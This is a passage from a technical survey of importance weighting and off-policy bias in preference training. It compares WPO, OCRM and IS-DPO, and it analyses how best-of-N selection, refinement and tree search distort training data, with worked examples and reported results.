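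Neither theorem covers the tree search that Xie and colleagues use to collect their pairs. The tree is up to date, but its pairs can leave out steps that the policy often takes and that get middling scores. The proofs do not address whether the elimination argument still holds when pairs are selected this way.

In the appendix to their paper, Xie and colleagues argue that the best pairs would combine a response from the optimal policy with one from the latest policy. They use the latest policy for both only because the optimal one is unavailable. This suggestion may be more relevant to search than either theorem, because a good search procedure is a rough substitute for the optimal policy. On this reasoning, the preferred response could come from search, while the rejected one should be something the policy writes when it answers directly. SPAR's pairs, which match an accepted revision with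 the actor's failed answer, already have this form.

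## Theory: reweighting search data to match the policy

Search changes how often each response appears in the training data. A developer who doesn't want to generate new data can instead change how much each example counts. If the policy gives a response twice as often as the search procedure does, each copy of it in the data counts double. This is importance weighting. Let μ(y) be the probability of response y in the data and ℓ(y) the loss on it. Then

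average of ℓ under the policy = Σ π(y) · ℓ(y) = Σ μ(y) · [π(y)/μ(y)] · ℓ(y)

The weighted average loss over the data therefore equals the average loss on the policy's own responses in expectation. This requires μ(y) to be positive wherever π(y) is, because reweighting can't account for responses that never appear in the data.

In the running example, best-of-4 selection returns A too rarely and B and C too often, so the weights are 2.92 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.27 for C.

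Weighting makes the average noisier because a few examples with large weights dominate it. This effect is usually measured by the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which equals the number of examples when all weights are equal. For a large dataset, it is the number of examples divided by the coverage coefficient, which is the average of π(y)/μ(y) over the policy's responses. That coefficient is 2.16 for best-of-4 data, so 1,000 responses have an effective sample size of about 462.

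### When weights are worth their cost

Whether this is a good trade depends on the model. Under covariate shift, inputs occur at different rates in training and in use, but the correct output for each input stays the same. For preference data, the input is a prompt with two responses, and the output is the judge's label. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) studied weighted maximum likelihood in this setting. If the model is misspecified, meaning that no parameter setting is exactly right, the best weight for a large sample is the density of the input in use divided by its density in training. Otherwise, it is best not to weight the data.

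Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, proves that the true parameter minimizes expected log loss without weights. On any single input, the expected log loss of another parameter exceeds that of the true one by a KL divergence, which is never negative. The true parameter is therefore best on every input, and so under every distribution of inputs. Fitting a misspecified model means trading errors on some inputs against errors on others. The best straight-line fit to y = x² has a slope of 1 for inputs between 0 and 1 and a slope of 5 for inputs between 2 and 3, so a fit to both ranges depends on how they are weighted.

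Shimodaira's result is asymptotic. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a version for finite samples. With n examples, the excess loss of unweighted maximum likelihood in the target setting is at most about

Tr( I_T · I_S⁻¹ ) / n

up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the training and target distributions, which measure how precisely data from each would determine the parameters. If the distributions are the same, the trace is just the number of parameters. It grows when the target depends on parameters that the training data barely constrain. Mismatch therefore has a cost even for a correct model, but Ge and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. Weighting best-of-4 data would then discard more than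 half of the effective sample to remove a bias that doesn't exist.

The examples include logistic regression, and the Bradley–Terry model with linear rewards is a logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features, so the result applies fairly directly to simple reward models. Applying it to a language model is an extrapolation, because the proof assumes a loss with a single minimum.

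Importance weights can help a great deal when the model is wrong. In the three-response example from Gopalan and colleagues, both DPO and IPO lower the average reward when one kind of comparison dominates the data, such as when the three possible pairs are compared 5, 5 and 50 times. The starting policy produces the three responses equally often, so sampling from it would produce each pair of different responses equally often. Importance weights restore that balance by giving each rare comparison a weight of 4 and each common one a weight of 0.4, which reduces the effective sample size from 60 comparisons to about 21.

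It is hard to tell whether large networks need reweighting, because they are flexible enough to be nearly correct but not exactly so. Ge and colleagues treat them as approximately well-specified. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) show that flexibility alone doesn't make reweighting unnecessary. They study kernel ridge regression, which covers both simple linear models and very flexible ones, and let the true function lie outside the model class. With more data, the fit converges to the best approximation under the weights used in training, so an unweighted fit converges to the best approximation for the training distribution rather than the target. The more flexible the model is, the smaller the difference between these two approximations.

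In a 2019 experiment by Byrd and Lipton, importance weights affected a deep classifier early in training but had little effect once it had separated the two classes. Something similar probably happens in DPO when labels are certain, as they are when the search score decides the winner. The model can then keep lowering the loss on every pair at once, so the weights mostly affect which pairs it fits first. But preference training usually lasts only one or two passes over the data, so the order may still matter.

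### From single responses to pairs

If both responses in a pair are independent draws from μ, the weight is the product of two ratios:

w(y⁺, y⁻) = [π(y⁺)/μ(y⁺)] · [π(y⁻)/μ(y⁻)]

The probability of the label cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The variance also multiplies, so for pairs of independent best-of-4 responses, the effective sample falls from 46 percent to 0.46², or about 21 percent.

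The cancellation requires a label that depends only on the two responses. Suppose a pipeline pairs a response from the refiner with one from the policy and always labels the refiner's as better. With exact weights, the preferred responses follow the policy's distribution, as the rejected ones already do. Each response then wins half of its weighted comparisons against any other, and the DPO optimum is the reference policy. The weights remove the entire training signal because the labels only indicated which procedure wrote each response.

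Best-versus-worst pairs violate the independence assumption. Among pairs of different responses drawn from the policy, 5.6 percent compare B with C. Among best-versus-worst pairs from four samples, only 0.55 percent do, because the worst of four is almost always A. A B–C pair should therefore get about 10 times the weight of an A–B pair. Multiplying separate ratios for the best and worst responses, which assumes they are independent, gives it 27 times the weight instead. When a pipeline chooses both responses from one batch, the denominator should be the joint probability of choosing them.

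### What goes in the denominator

Computing the policy's probability for a response takes one pass through the model, but computing the probability that a search procedure would have returned that response can be much harder.

For best-of-N, the formula for the winner gives

w(y) = π(y) / [F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ] ≈ 1 / [N · F(y)ᴺ⁻¹]

where F(y) is again the probability that a single sample is no better than y. The approximation holds when each response is individually rare. It needs no token probabilities, only the response's rank among the policy's samples. In best-of-4 data, a response at the policy's median gets a weight of 2, and one at the tenth percentile gets a weight of 250. The formula assumes that all N samples are independent, that they come from one fixed policy at one sampling temperature, that the scorer always gives the same response the same score, and that no later filter removes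 winners. The developer also has to estimate F from extra scored samples, because a winner always ranks first in its own batch.

The 46 percent figure is optimistic for real models because it depends on the worst response, A, being so common that it often wins anyway. If the policy had ten equally likely responses of different quality, the worst would win a best-of-4 draw once in 10,000 times and get a weight of 1,000. The effective sample would be below 1 percent. With a continuous range of rewards and no ties, the average squared weight is infinite for any N above one. A developer who still has the whole batch can avoid the problem by choosing two of its responses at random, which gives on-policy pairs without weights.

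In tree search, the probability of choosing a step depends on every earlier visit. In the pen problem, the search tries the second opening on the tenth visit because the first nine visits all failed. If one had succeeded, the first opening would have scored higher and the search would have stayed with it. Given the full history, the rule always picks the same next step, so that step has probability 1, which is not useful to divide by. The unconditional probability is an average over all the trees the search might have built, and a developer could estimate it only by running the search many times. A developer could instead weight individual branches.

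For refinement, the probability of an output is a sum over everything that could have led to it:

μ(y | x) = Σ over drafts d and critiques c of π(d | x) · κ(c | x, d) · ρ(y | x, d, c)

Here κ is the distribution of critiques and ρ is the distribution of revisions. The sum runs over every possible draft and critique, which is too many to compute exactly. Sampling a few drafts gives a poor estimate, because most drafts are very unlikely to lead to the given revision. For example, a draft of Hansel and Gretel would almost never be revised into Little Red Riding Hood.

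In theory, the pipeline can avoid the sum by weighting each revision by π(y | x)/ρ(y | x, d, c), using the draft d and critique c that produced it. Averaged over drafts and critiques, this weight has the correct expected value, provided that each draft could lead to any response the policy can give. But it varies even more than the exact weight. If each token of a 200-token revision has a probability of 0.9 with the draft and critique in view and 0.5 without them, the ratio is about 10⁻⁵¹. If the pipeline also has an acceptance step and the judge rejects every response of some kind, those responses have zero probability in the data, and reweighting cannot recover them.

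Suppose, though, that the exact denominator were available. The refiner in the running example returns D half of the time, so D gets a weight of 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002, while A, B and C each get a weight of 2. Among 100,000 refined responses, the roughly 50,000 copies of D would together count as a tenth of an example. The effective sample size is 50 percent, slightly better than for best-of-4, even though the correction has nearly eliminated the influence of D, the response the refiner found. This is possible because effective sample size measures how noisy the weighted average is, not whether the data still contain what the developer wanted.

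### Clipping, flattening and mixture ratios

Practitioners usually make the weights less extreme and accept some bias in return. Clipping replaces any weight above a cap with the cap. Flattening raises each weight to a power η between 0 and 1. A mixture ratio replaces the denominator μ with αμ + (1 − α)π, which keeps every weight below 1/(1 − α). The table shows the share of the total weight that each preferred response in the best-of-4 example receives under each method.

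| Weights | A | B | C | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 100% |
| Exact | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 46% |
| Clipped at 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 80% |
| Flattened, η = 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 78% |
| Mixture, α = 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 79% |

All three stop roughly halfway between the data and the policy and recover most of the lost sample. A misspecified model then converges to the best fit for that intermediate distribution, and more data won't remove the bias. Stopping partway can still be better when data is limited. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that their estimator can converge faster with a suitable clipping threshold than with the exact weights.

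The methods affect rare discoveries differently. A cap limits only large weights, so it leaves D's weight in the refiner data at two in a million, and a mixture ratio barely changes it. Flattening lowers large weights and also raises small ones. D's weight becomes 0.0014 with η = 0.5 and 0.987 with η = 0.001, which leaves D almost uncorrected.

### WPO: weighting by the policy's probability

Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), the best-known weighting method for DPO, omits the denominator of the importance weight. *WPO* imagines the current policy generating endless pairs of responses, with a filter that keeps only pairs already labeled in the preference dataset. Each pair would appear in the filtered data in proportion to π(y⁺ | x) · π(y⁻ | x), so WPO multiplies the pair's DPO loss by that product.

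The raw product is far too small and variable to use for long answers, so Zhou and colleagues take the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

w(x, y) = exp( (1/|y|) · Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) )

where |y| is the number of tokens. This weight is still low for on-policy responses to prompts on which the model is uncertain. Their default version corrects for that by dividing each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled at that position, which is the sum of the squared probabilities over the vocabulary. If the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, either one gets a weight of 1. Training treats the weights as constants. Otherwise, as *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out, the model could lower its loss by manipulating the weights instead of learning the preferences.

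Zhou and colleagues tested WPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 63,000 pairs written by other models, including GPT-4. They measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4-turbo's, with a correction for length. WPO raised this rate from 28.2 to 33.8 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and from 20.6 to 24.4 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, averaged over five runs. For Mistral, WPO without its correction for uncertainty reached 22.0 percent. WPO also raised IPO's rate from 25.0 to 29.4 percent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO doesn't fully close the gap to training with on-policy data.

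Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) raise the theoretical objection in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The correct weight is π/μ, which is proportional to π only if μ is uniform over all responses. For example, data that already come from the policy need no correction, but weighting them by π gives each response a total weight proportional to π². In the running example, this raises A's share from 70 to 88 percent and lowers C's from 5 to 0.5 percent. Zhou and colleagues' derivation works for a fixed list of pairs that each appear once, but it does not account for the list being a sample in which likely responses had a better chance of appearing.

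Length normalization and the correction for uncertainty reduce this distortion, but they also take the method further from any exact formula. WPO is best understood as a rule that gives less influence to responses that are unlikely under the policy. Unlike the correct ratio, it can be applied to UltraFeedback without knowing the probabilities of the responses under the models that wrote them. *InCo-DPO* (2025) uses a similar consistency weight, usually above 0.9 for on-policy responses and below 0.6 for off-policy ones, and aims to raise the reward of the training responses while keeping them consistent with the policy.

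### OCRM: correcting the reward model

Ackermann and colleagues apply the full ratio in reinforcement learning, where a reward model learns from pairs written by the starting policy π¹ and then scores a policy that keeps changing. They assume that the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly. Let θ° be its best parameters for pairs from π¹, and θ* its best parameters for pairs from the current policy πⁱ. By the definition of θ*,

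loss of θ° on pairs from πⁱ ≥ loss of θ* on pairs from πⁱ

θ° and θ* are guaranteed to be equal only when πⁱ = π¹, which is usually true only at the first update. After that, even with unlimited comparisons from π¹, the estimate converges to θ°, so it is inconsistent for θ*. The direction in which training moves the policy is generally inconsistent too. This is Shimodaira's misspecified case, and here the shift occurs because training changes the policy.

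Weighting each old pair by the product of πⁱ/π¹ for its two responses makes the estimate consistent again without any new samples or labels. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted estimate's loss exceeds the best possible loss by at most

4W · R + W · C · √( (2/n) · log(2/δ) )

Here n is the number of pairs, W is the largest weight, C is the largest loss on a single pair, and R measures how easily the reward model can fit random labels. Keeping the second term constant requires W² times as much data. For independent best-of-4 pairs in the running example, W is 8.5 and W² is 72. Language models can produce much larger weights. If the new policy makes each token of a 106-token response 10 percent more likely than before, the response's probability ratio is about 24,000, and the ratio for two such responses is about 600 million.

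Retraining the reward model after every policy update would be too slow, so Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM) works in stages. It trains a reward model on the weighted pairs, runs reinforcement learning for 100,000 samples, computes new weights for the same pairs under the new policy, and repeats. Each stage measures the KL penalty from the previous stage's policy instead of the original one, because the new reward model should be accurate near the latest policy. In the main experiments, a large reward model labels the training pairs and judges the results. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each method's response beat the reference response. PPO is the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this task, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model uses a variant called GRPO.

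| Task and model | DPO | WPO | PPO or GRPO | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 47.0 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 64.5 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 71.5 | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 10.9 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

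OCRM has the highest score in every row, with large gains on summaries and small ones on the chatbot task. With GPT-4.1 nano as both labeler and judge, it also beat PPO on summaries, 70.4 to 57.0 percent. WPO beat DPO in only three of the six settings, although Ackermann and colleagues describe its improvement as consistent. Only the first row shows averages over several runs.

It is much less clear how much of the gain comes from the weights. The language-model experiments flatten the weights with η = 0.001. At that setting, a probability ratio of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ gives a weight of only 2, so the weights are nearly equal. Ackermann and colleagues compare the setting to a geometric mean over tokens, but for a 106-token response that would require η of about 0.009. Larger values of η didn't help consistently. In a two-stage test, win rates were 74.3, 70.0, 74.3 and 72.2 percent for η from 0.001 to 0.03,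 compared with 64.4 percent for PPO.

In a separate ablation with a single run per method, PPO reached 59.6 percent. Changing only the KL reference raised this to 67.5 percent, and full OCRM reached 68.6 percent with two stages and 71.7 percent with three. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the policy move further from its starting point, as iterative DPO does when it replaces its reference each round. No ablation retrains the reward model with equal weights, which would isolate the effect of weighting. The inconsistency argument is sound, but these experiments are weak evidence that importance weights fix the problem in practice.

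### Weighting DPO by the full ratio

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same ratio to DPO because DPO's implicit KL penalty depends on which model generated the pairs. Let m be the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' log-ratios to the reference. Near m = 0, the DPO loss is approximately a constant, minus a multiple of the average of m, plus a multiple of the average of m². The m term rewards fitting the preferences, and the m² term penalizes moving away from the reference. If the pairs come from the current policy, the gradient of this penalty is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference. If they come from the reference, the two gradients stop being proportional as the policy moves away, and the penalty no longer restrains responses outside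 the data.

IS-DPO multiplies each pair's loss by π(y⁺)π(y⁻)/[π_ref(y⁺)π_ref(y⁻)]. The weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the on-policy DPO loss if the pairs came from the reference model and the policy and the reference model have the same support. In a test with four possible actions, the gradient of the weighted penalty stayed close to the true KL gradient at every β tried. The gradient of the unweighted penalty diverged from the true gradient at small β and sometimes pointed in an opposing direction.

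Nguyen and colleagues clip the product. On a summarization task, a cap of about 2.7 worked best, with a win rate of about 92 percent. A cap that low removes most of the correction for responses that have become much more likely. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on dialogue, GPT-4 rated IS-DPO's answers above the dataset's preferred answers 74.0 percent of the time, against 71.1 percent for DPO and 67.2 percent for χPO. On AlpacaEval 2, χPO was slightly ahead, with 6.9 percent against 6.3. The dialogue pairs didn't come from the reference policy, so the unbiasedness theorem doesn't cover these results.

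The clearest benefit was stability. At β = 0.01, DPO and several regularized variants peaked after 30 to 40 percent of the data and then got worse, while IS-DPO leveled off. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the leveling off to the weights, which shrank during training until few pairs still had much influence. If the pairs were sampled from the reference, the average of π/π_ref over infinitely many samples would stay at 1. A falling average on a finite dataset therefore suggests that probability is moving to responses the dataset doesn't contain. On this view, IS-DPO acts as automatic early stopping.

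A more basic problem for search data is that IS-DPO's ratio corrects only for staleness, the change in the policy since the round began, and not for selection or hidden context. At the start of a round, the policy and the reference are the same, so every weight is 1 whether the pairs came from direct sampling, best-of-16 selection or a refiner. OCRM has the same limitation, and Ackermann and colleagues state that their method needs the data policy's probability for every training response.

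Despite the "importance sampling" in its title, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) uses a ratio that doesn't correct for where the responses came from. It treats the label as the action and sets the data probability to one half, since each pair could carry either label. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) derives the proper weights but then drops them, on the grounds that they are noisy and take a lot of computation to estimate, and that the candidates come from a policy close to the current one. That reasoning is plausible for fresh direct samples, but it wouldn't apply to a refiner that makes a rare response 500,000 times as common.

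Image generation provides a test with a much larger mismatch. *SIPO* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image model, on 700,000 preference-labeled images that came from stronger models and that it could hardly reproduce. Ordinary DPO made the model worse. Importance weights prevented the damage but brought no clear improvement. The comparison with language models is loose, because diffusion models build an image over many small steps and these weights apply to each step. Still, the result resembles the calculation for D, in that weights can protect a model from data it would never produce but also stop it from learning much from that data.

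### Which distribution to match

A reward model needs to be accurate on the current policy's responses, because reinforcement learning will use it to score them, so the correction has a clear target. The target is less clear for DPO, which has no separate reinforcement learning stage. If DPO's model is misspecified, the errors that matter most are on the responses the trained policy will give, and search is meant to make those different from the current policy's responses.

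In the running example, weighting the refiner's data toward the ideal trained policy at β = 0.1 gives C a weight of about 28 and D a weight of 0.6. D's weight is only two in a million when the target is the current policy. Using the ideal policy therefore keeps the discovery, but the effective sample falls to about 5 percent because the refiner seldom returns C. At β = 1, the ideal policy hardly ever gives D, so D's weight is about two in 100,000. The right weight for a searched response thus depends on how far the developer wants the policy to move. Nobody knows the ideal policy in advance, so methods such as IS-DPO and OCRM use the current policy and update the weights as it changes. This works only if training approaches the ideal policy gradually, and training can't start from a response whose initial weight is almost zero.

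*What Matters in Data for DPO?* shows that DPO raises the probability of a preferred response if the response appears in the dataset and the model underestimates how often it beats the alternatives. Reweighting the data exactly to match the current policy effectively removes D from the dataset, so training can't correct the model's estimate for D.

A less drastic target is an equal mixture of the policy's distribution and the refiner's. A, B and C then get weights of 1.5 and D gets 0.5, which gives an effective sample size of 80 percent of the original. A developer can get the same mixture without computing weights by adding an equal number of samples drawn directly from the policy.

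The two responses in a pair may also need different targets. Zhou and colleagues got results about as good as full WPO when they weighted pairs only by the rejected response, but worse than plain DPO in most settings when they weighted only by the preferred response. Because their weights aren't true ratios, this only indirectly supports the kind of pair that Xie and colleagues' argument favors, with the preferred response from search and the rejected one from the policy. If the rejected response is already a direct sample from the current policy, its exact weight is 1, so it needs no reweighting.

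## Theory: the bias that branching and selection add to tree samples

A search tree can be off-policy even if the current policy generated every step in it. The search continues some prefixes (partial responses) more often than others, and it usually selects them based on how earlier attempts turned out. Both practices change how often each prefix appears in the data.

Suppose a search samples ten openings for the pen problem and gets the usual mix of nine "each pen costs €2" and one "twelve pens make four groups of three". It then writes one continuation for each wrong opening and three for the right one. Three of the twelve complete solutions, or 25 percent, now have the right opening, compared with 10 percent when the policy answers directly. This imbalance is easy to correct by counting each of the three continuations as a third of a solution, which returns the right opening's share to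 10 percent.

### The Branch Aggregation Lemma

*OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng et al., 2026) extends this correction to trees of any shape. It concerns the policy gradient, the direction in which reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters to raise its average reward. The usual way to estimate it is to sample responses from the policy and add up a contribution from every token. Each contribution depends on how much better the response did than expected.

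In a tree, the root has weight 1. At each branch point, the continuations divide their parent's weight in shares α that add up to one:

W(child) = W(parent) · α(child)

Write h(x) for the contribution of step x. The Branch Aggregation Lemma states that

average over trees of Σ W(x) · h(x) = average over ordinary responses of Σ h(x)

The lemma requires the current policy to sample every step given the prefix before it, and the search to fix the number of continuations and their shares before sampling any of them. The number and shares can depend on the prefix, so the search may always sample three continuations after "four groups of three". It may not sample more continuations when the first one fails.

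The proof works backward from the ends of the tree. Given the prefix, each continuation has the same expected total as an ordinary continuation by the policy. A weighted average of these totals has the same expected value, as long as the weights add up to one and don't depend on the outcomes. Repeating this argument at each earlier branch point gives the result for the whole tree.

For example, suppose a 100-token prefix branches into three 100-token suffixes. Half of the tokens in an ordinary response come after the branch point, but in the tree 300 of the 400 tokens do, so a plain sum over the tree counts the suffixes three times relative to the prefix. Weighting each suffix by one third gives the prefix and the suffixes equal total weight again. If one suffix earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the prefix gets credit for the average reward, one third.

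Removing duplicate prefixes is not enough to correct the bias from branching. *ClawGym II* (2026), which trains agents on tree-shaped records of their runs, counts each shared prefix once and each separate continuation in full, to keep heavily branched runs from dominating. In the three-suffix example, this method gives the plain sum.

Lu and colleagues tested the correction on a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with 16,384 math prompts. They branched each response at its midpoint, added as many as 15 new suffixes, and compared the resulting gradients with a reference gradient from 32 independent responses per prompt. They measured bias as the size of the difference from the reference gradient, divided by the size of the reference gradient.

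| Estimator | No added suffixes | 15 added suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.125 | 0.488 |
| Branch weights | 0.125 | about 0.125 |

With no added suffixes, both estimators are ordinary sampling, so the 0.125 is mostly noise from the finite samples. The weighted estimator stayed between 0.122 and 0.126 throughout. The test breaks the lemma's second condition, because the midpoint depends on the original response's length, but this seems to have had little effect.

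The plain sum's direction was more accurate than one would expect from its bias. With 15 added suffixes and four trees per prompt, its cosine similarity to the reference was 0.947, compared with 0.988 for the weighted estimator. By these figures, more than half of the plain sum's squared error was in the gradient's length, and optimizers such as Adam largely cancel differences in length.

### When the search reacts to outcomes

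Most searches break the second condition by design, because their advantage over plain sampling comes from directing more effort where earlier results suggest it will help. Suppose the policy succeeds half the time from some prefix, and the search samples a second continuation only if the first fails. Half the trees then contain a single success, and the other half contain a failure and a second attempt, with an average reward of 0.25. The average over all trees is 0.625, although the true success rate is 0.5 and the policy wrote every continuation. The estimate is too high because a first failure shares its tree's weight with the second attempt, while a first success keeps its full weight.

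Dropping the weights causes a different error. If two equally common prefixes have success rates of 0.2 and 0.8 and the same retry rule applies, the harder prefix supplies 60 percent of the continuations. The plain average success rate is then 0.44 and the weighted average is 0.58, while the true rate is 0.5. Weighting by equal shares therefore restores the balance between prefixes but distorts the outcomes after each one.

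The search that Lu and colleagues propose, On-Policy Parallel Tree Search (OPTS), resembles this retry rule. It follows the best path found so far and branches where the expected result of a fresh continuation most exceeds the result already observed. They bound the bias of the resulting gradient by

ε₀ + 2ρC + ε_backup

The first term, ε₀, is the bias the estimator would have without any search. C is the largest possible size of a gradient from one path. The derivation of ρ starts from the tree's first path, which is an ordinary sample from the policy. Each extra branch takes away at most half of this path's remaining weight, so after j extra branches the path keeps at least 2^(−j). The search can influence only the rest, which is at most 1 − 2^(−j), and ρ is the average of this bound over all trees. If 30 percent of trees get extra branches and none gets more than three, ρ is at most about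 0.26.

The last term comes from how OPTS assigns credit to prefixes. When the same tokens always give the same result, as in math problems, OPTS values a prefix by the best continuation found instead of the average. In the three-suffix example, the prefix gets a value of 1 instead of one third. Training then raises the probability of a promising prefix before the policy can reliably finish the solution. This is useful if the policy learns to finish it, but misleading otherwise.

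The bound shows what drives the bias but is far too loose to predict how large the bias will be. For responses of up to 2,048 tokens, with rewards and values between 0 and 1 and the settings used for the language models, C is about five million times the largest gradient of a single token's log-probability. In direct measurements with equal numbers of branches, OPTS with branch weights had modestly more bias than branching every response at token 128, but it found correct answers to more prompts.

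Search finds correct answers to slightly more problems than independent sampling does. On 902 math problems, with an average of 8 attempts per problem and a checker to guide the search, OPTS found a correct answer to 75.6 percent, compared with 73.0 percent for independent sampling. With 128 attempts, the figures were 82.6 and 80.8 percent. In a preference pipeline, the extra problems would otherwise yield no pair with a correct preferred response.

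Training on these trees raised the average accuracy of four Qwen3 models by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points over PPO with the same number of attempts. The ablation that isolates the branch weights used simulated robots instead. There, the full method beat PPO, which uses no search, by 18.7 percent on average. The version without weights, which trains on biased tree data, still beat PPO by 11.5 percent.

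### How other tree methods treat the bias

Some methods avoid the problem by growing a regular tree. *TreeRPO* (2025) samples the same number of next steps at each point, up to a depth limit, and values each step by the average result of its descendants. Before any pruning, this tree meets the lemma's conditions. *CARL* (2025) describes another method, which divides a step's reward by the square root of the number of leaves below it. This reduces the influence of heavily expanded prefixes, but a final step keeps its full reward however many siblings it has, so the method isn't a substitute for branch weights.

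*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a search that depends heavily on outcomes. It compares all the unexpanded steps in a tree and continues from the one with the highest priority, which depends mainly on how well its parent has done. If no solution is correct, the search selects the incorrect one the model was most confident in. The training objective has no branch weights, and its probability ratio between the new and old policies corrects for changes in the policy during an update, not for the search's choices.

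The step values are also biased by design. Once a step has been part of a correct solution, later failures no longer lower its value, because Wu and colleagues want to avoid punishing a useful step for mistakes that come after it. A step halfway through a solution therefore gets a value of 0.46 whether it succeeded on its only visit or succeeded on the first of ten and failed on the rest. The method also adds up successes without dividing by the number of visits, so a halfway step that succeeded on all four of its visits gets 0.96. A smooth cap on the values limits the effect of repeated visits but doesn't remove it.

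Even so, DeepSearch raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on six math benchmarks from 61.70 to 62.95 percent, using 330 GPU hours. Continuing ordinary reinforcement learning for up to 1,883 GPU hours reached at most 62.08 percent. An early version of DeepSearch with a simpler value rule lowered the score to 60.27 percent. Wu and colleagues don't measure the gradient bias or test branch weights, so their results show that a biased method can work but not how much the bias hurts performance.

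Huang, Nguyen and Zimmer (2025), in *Tree-OPO*, accept a different distribution of prefixes and build the objective around it. A stronger teacher model runs tree search in advance, and the method cuts its solutions into prefixes of different lengths. The student then completes prefixes drawn at random from this collection. The objective is

average over teacher prefixes p of [ average reward when the student completes p ]

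The teacher writes the prefixes and the student completes them, so only the completions are on-policy, given the prefix. Longer prefixes are usually easier to complete, so the student gets some successes to learn from on problems it could rarely solve without a prefix.

Raw rewards are misleading when easy and hard prefixes are mixed. If the student succeeds from one prefix 90 percent of the time and from another 20 percent of the time, a success from the second is much more informative. Tree-OPO therefore subtracts an estimate of each prefix's success rate from the reward, so the two successes count for 0.1 and 0.8 before a final centering step. This makes rewards from different prefixes easier to compare and reduces noise. It also improved accuracy over the standard method on grade-school math problems.

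However, it doesn't change how often each prefix appears. Huang, Nguyen and Zimmer prove that their gradient estimate is unbiased for the student's ordinary average reward, but the proof assumes that the prefixes come from the student's own policy. With the teacher's prefixes, the estimate is unbiased only for the objective above. Their optional importance weights don't correct the prefixes either, because they compare the student's and teacher's probabilities only for the completion.

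### Search as regularized policy improvement

How far search moves the data from the policy depends on the rule for choosing steps. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, analyze the rule used by AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go. It is the same rule that the search follows in the pen example. They show that the share of visits each step receives approximates the distribution p that maximizes

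average of Q under p − λ · KL(π ‖ p),  with λ = c · √N / (k + N)

Here N is the number of visits so far and k is the number of candidate steps. The solution is

p(a) = λ · π(a) / (v − Q(a))

where v is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The pen search made 110 visits to two openings, so λ is about 0.094, and the formula gives the correct opening a probability of 0.917. Its actual share of the visits, after adding one to each count as Grill and colleagues do, was 0.911.

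This resembles the objective of preference training, a reward minus a KL penalty, but the penalty shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so a longer search moves further from the policy. In preference training, a developer normally sets β in advance. The search's KL divergence also runs in the opposite direction, so it heavily penalizes abandoning steps that the policy often takes but only lightly penalizes adding probability to steps that the policy almost never takes. Suppose a step that the policy takes one time in a million has a value of 1 and the alternatives have a value of 0. The search formula with λ = 0.1 gives that step 90 percent of the probability, while the preference-training formula with β = 0.1 gives it about 2 percent.

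The search has to find the step first. If every other step fails, the rule tries a one-in-a-million step after about a million visits, which is about as many attempts as direct sampling would need. If a common step succeeds half of the time, the rule doesn't try even a one-in-a-hundred step until about 2,700 visits, assuming c = 1 and a starting value of zero. Language-model searches usually consider only a few next steps sampled from the policy, which further limits the steps they can find. Tree search can therefore make an uncommon step dominant, but unlike the refiner, it rarely reaches anything as improbable as D in the running example.

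These changes multiply over a whole response. If a solution needs five steps that each have a probability of 0.1, the policy writes it once in 100,000 attempts on average. If the search raises each step's probability to 0.917, the solution's probability rises to 65 percent. So a search can use only steps that are plausible under the policy and still produce complete responses that the policy would almost never write.

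"Improvement" here means improvement according to the search's own values. Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026) point out in *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* that better results under approximate values don't guarantee better true results. A longer search relies more on those values and less on the policy, so systematic errors in a language model's step scores matter more.

### Preference pairs between siblings

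Lu and colleagues study policy gradients, and Grill and colleagues study search for reinforcement learning, so applying their results to DPO is an inference. The connection is closest for step-level DPO, as in the system of Xie and colleagues, where the two responses in a pair are alternative next steps after the same prefix. The prefix is in effect part of the prompt, because the loss contains the probability of each step given the prefix but not the probability of the prefix itself. Comparing the two steps can therefore be sound even if the policy would rarely reach that prefix.

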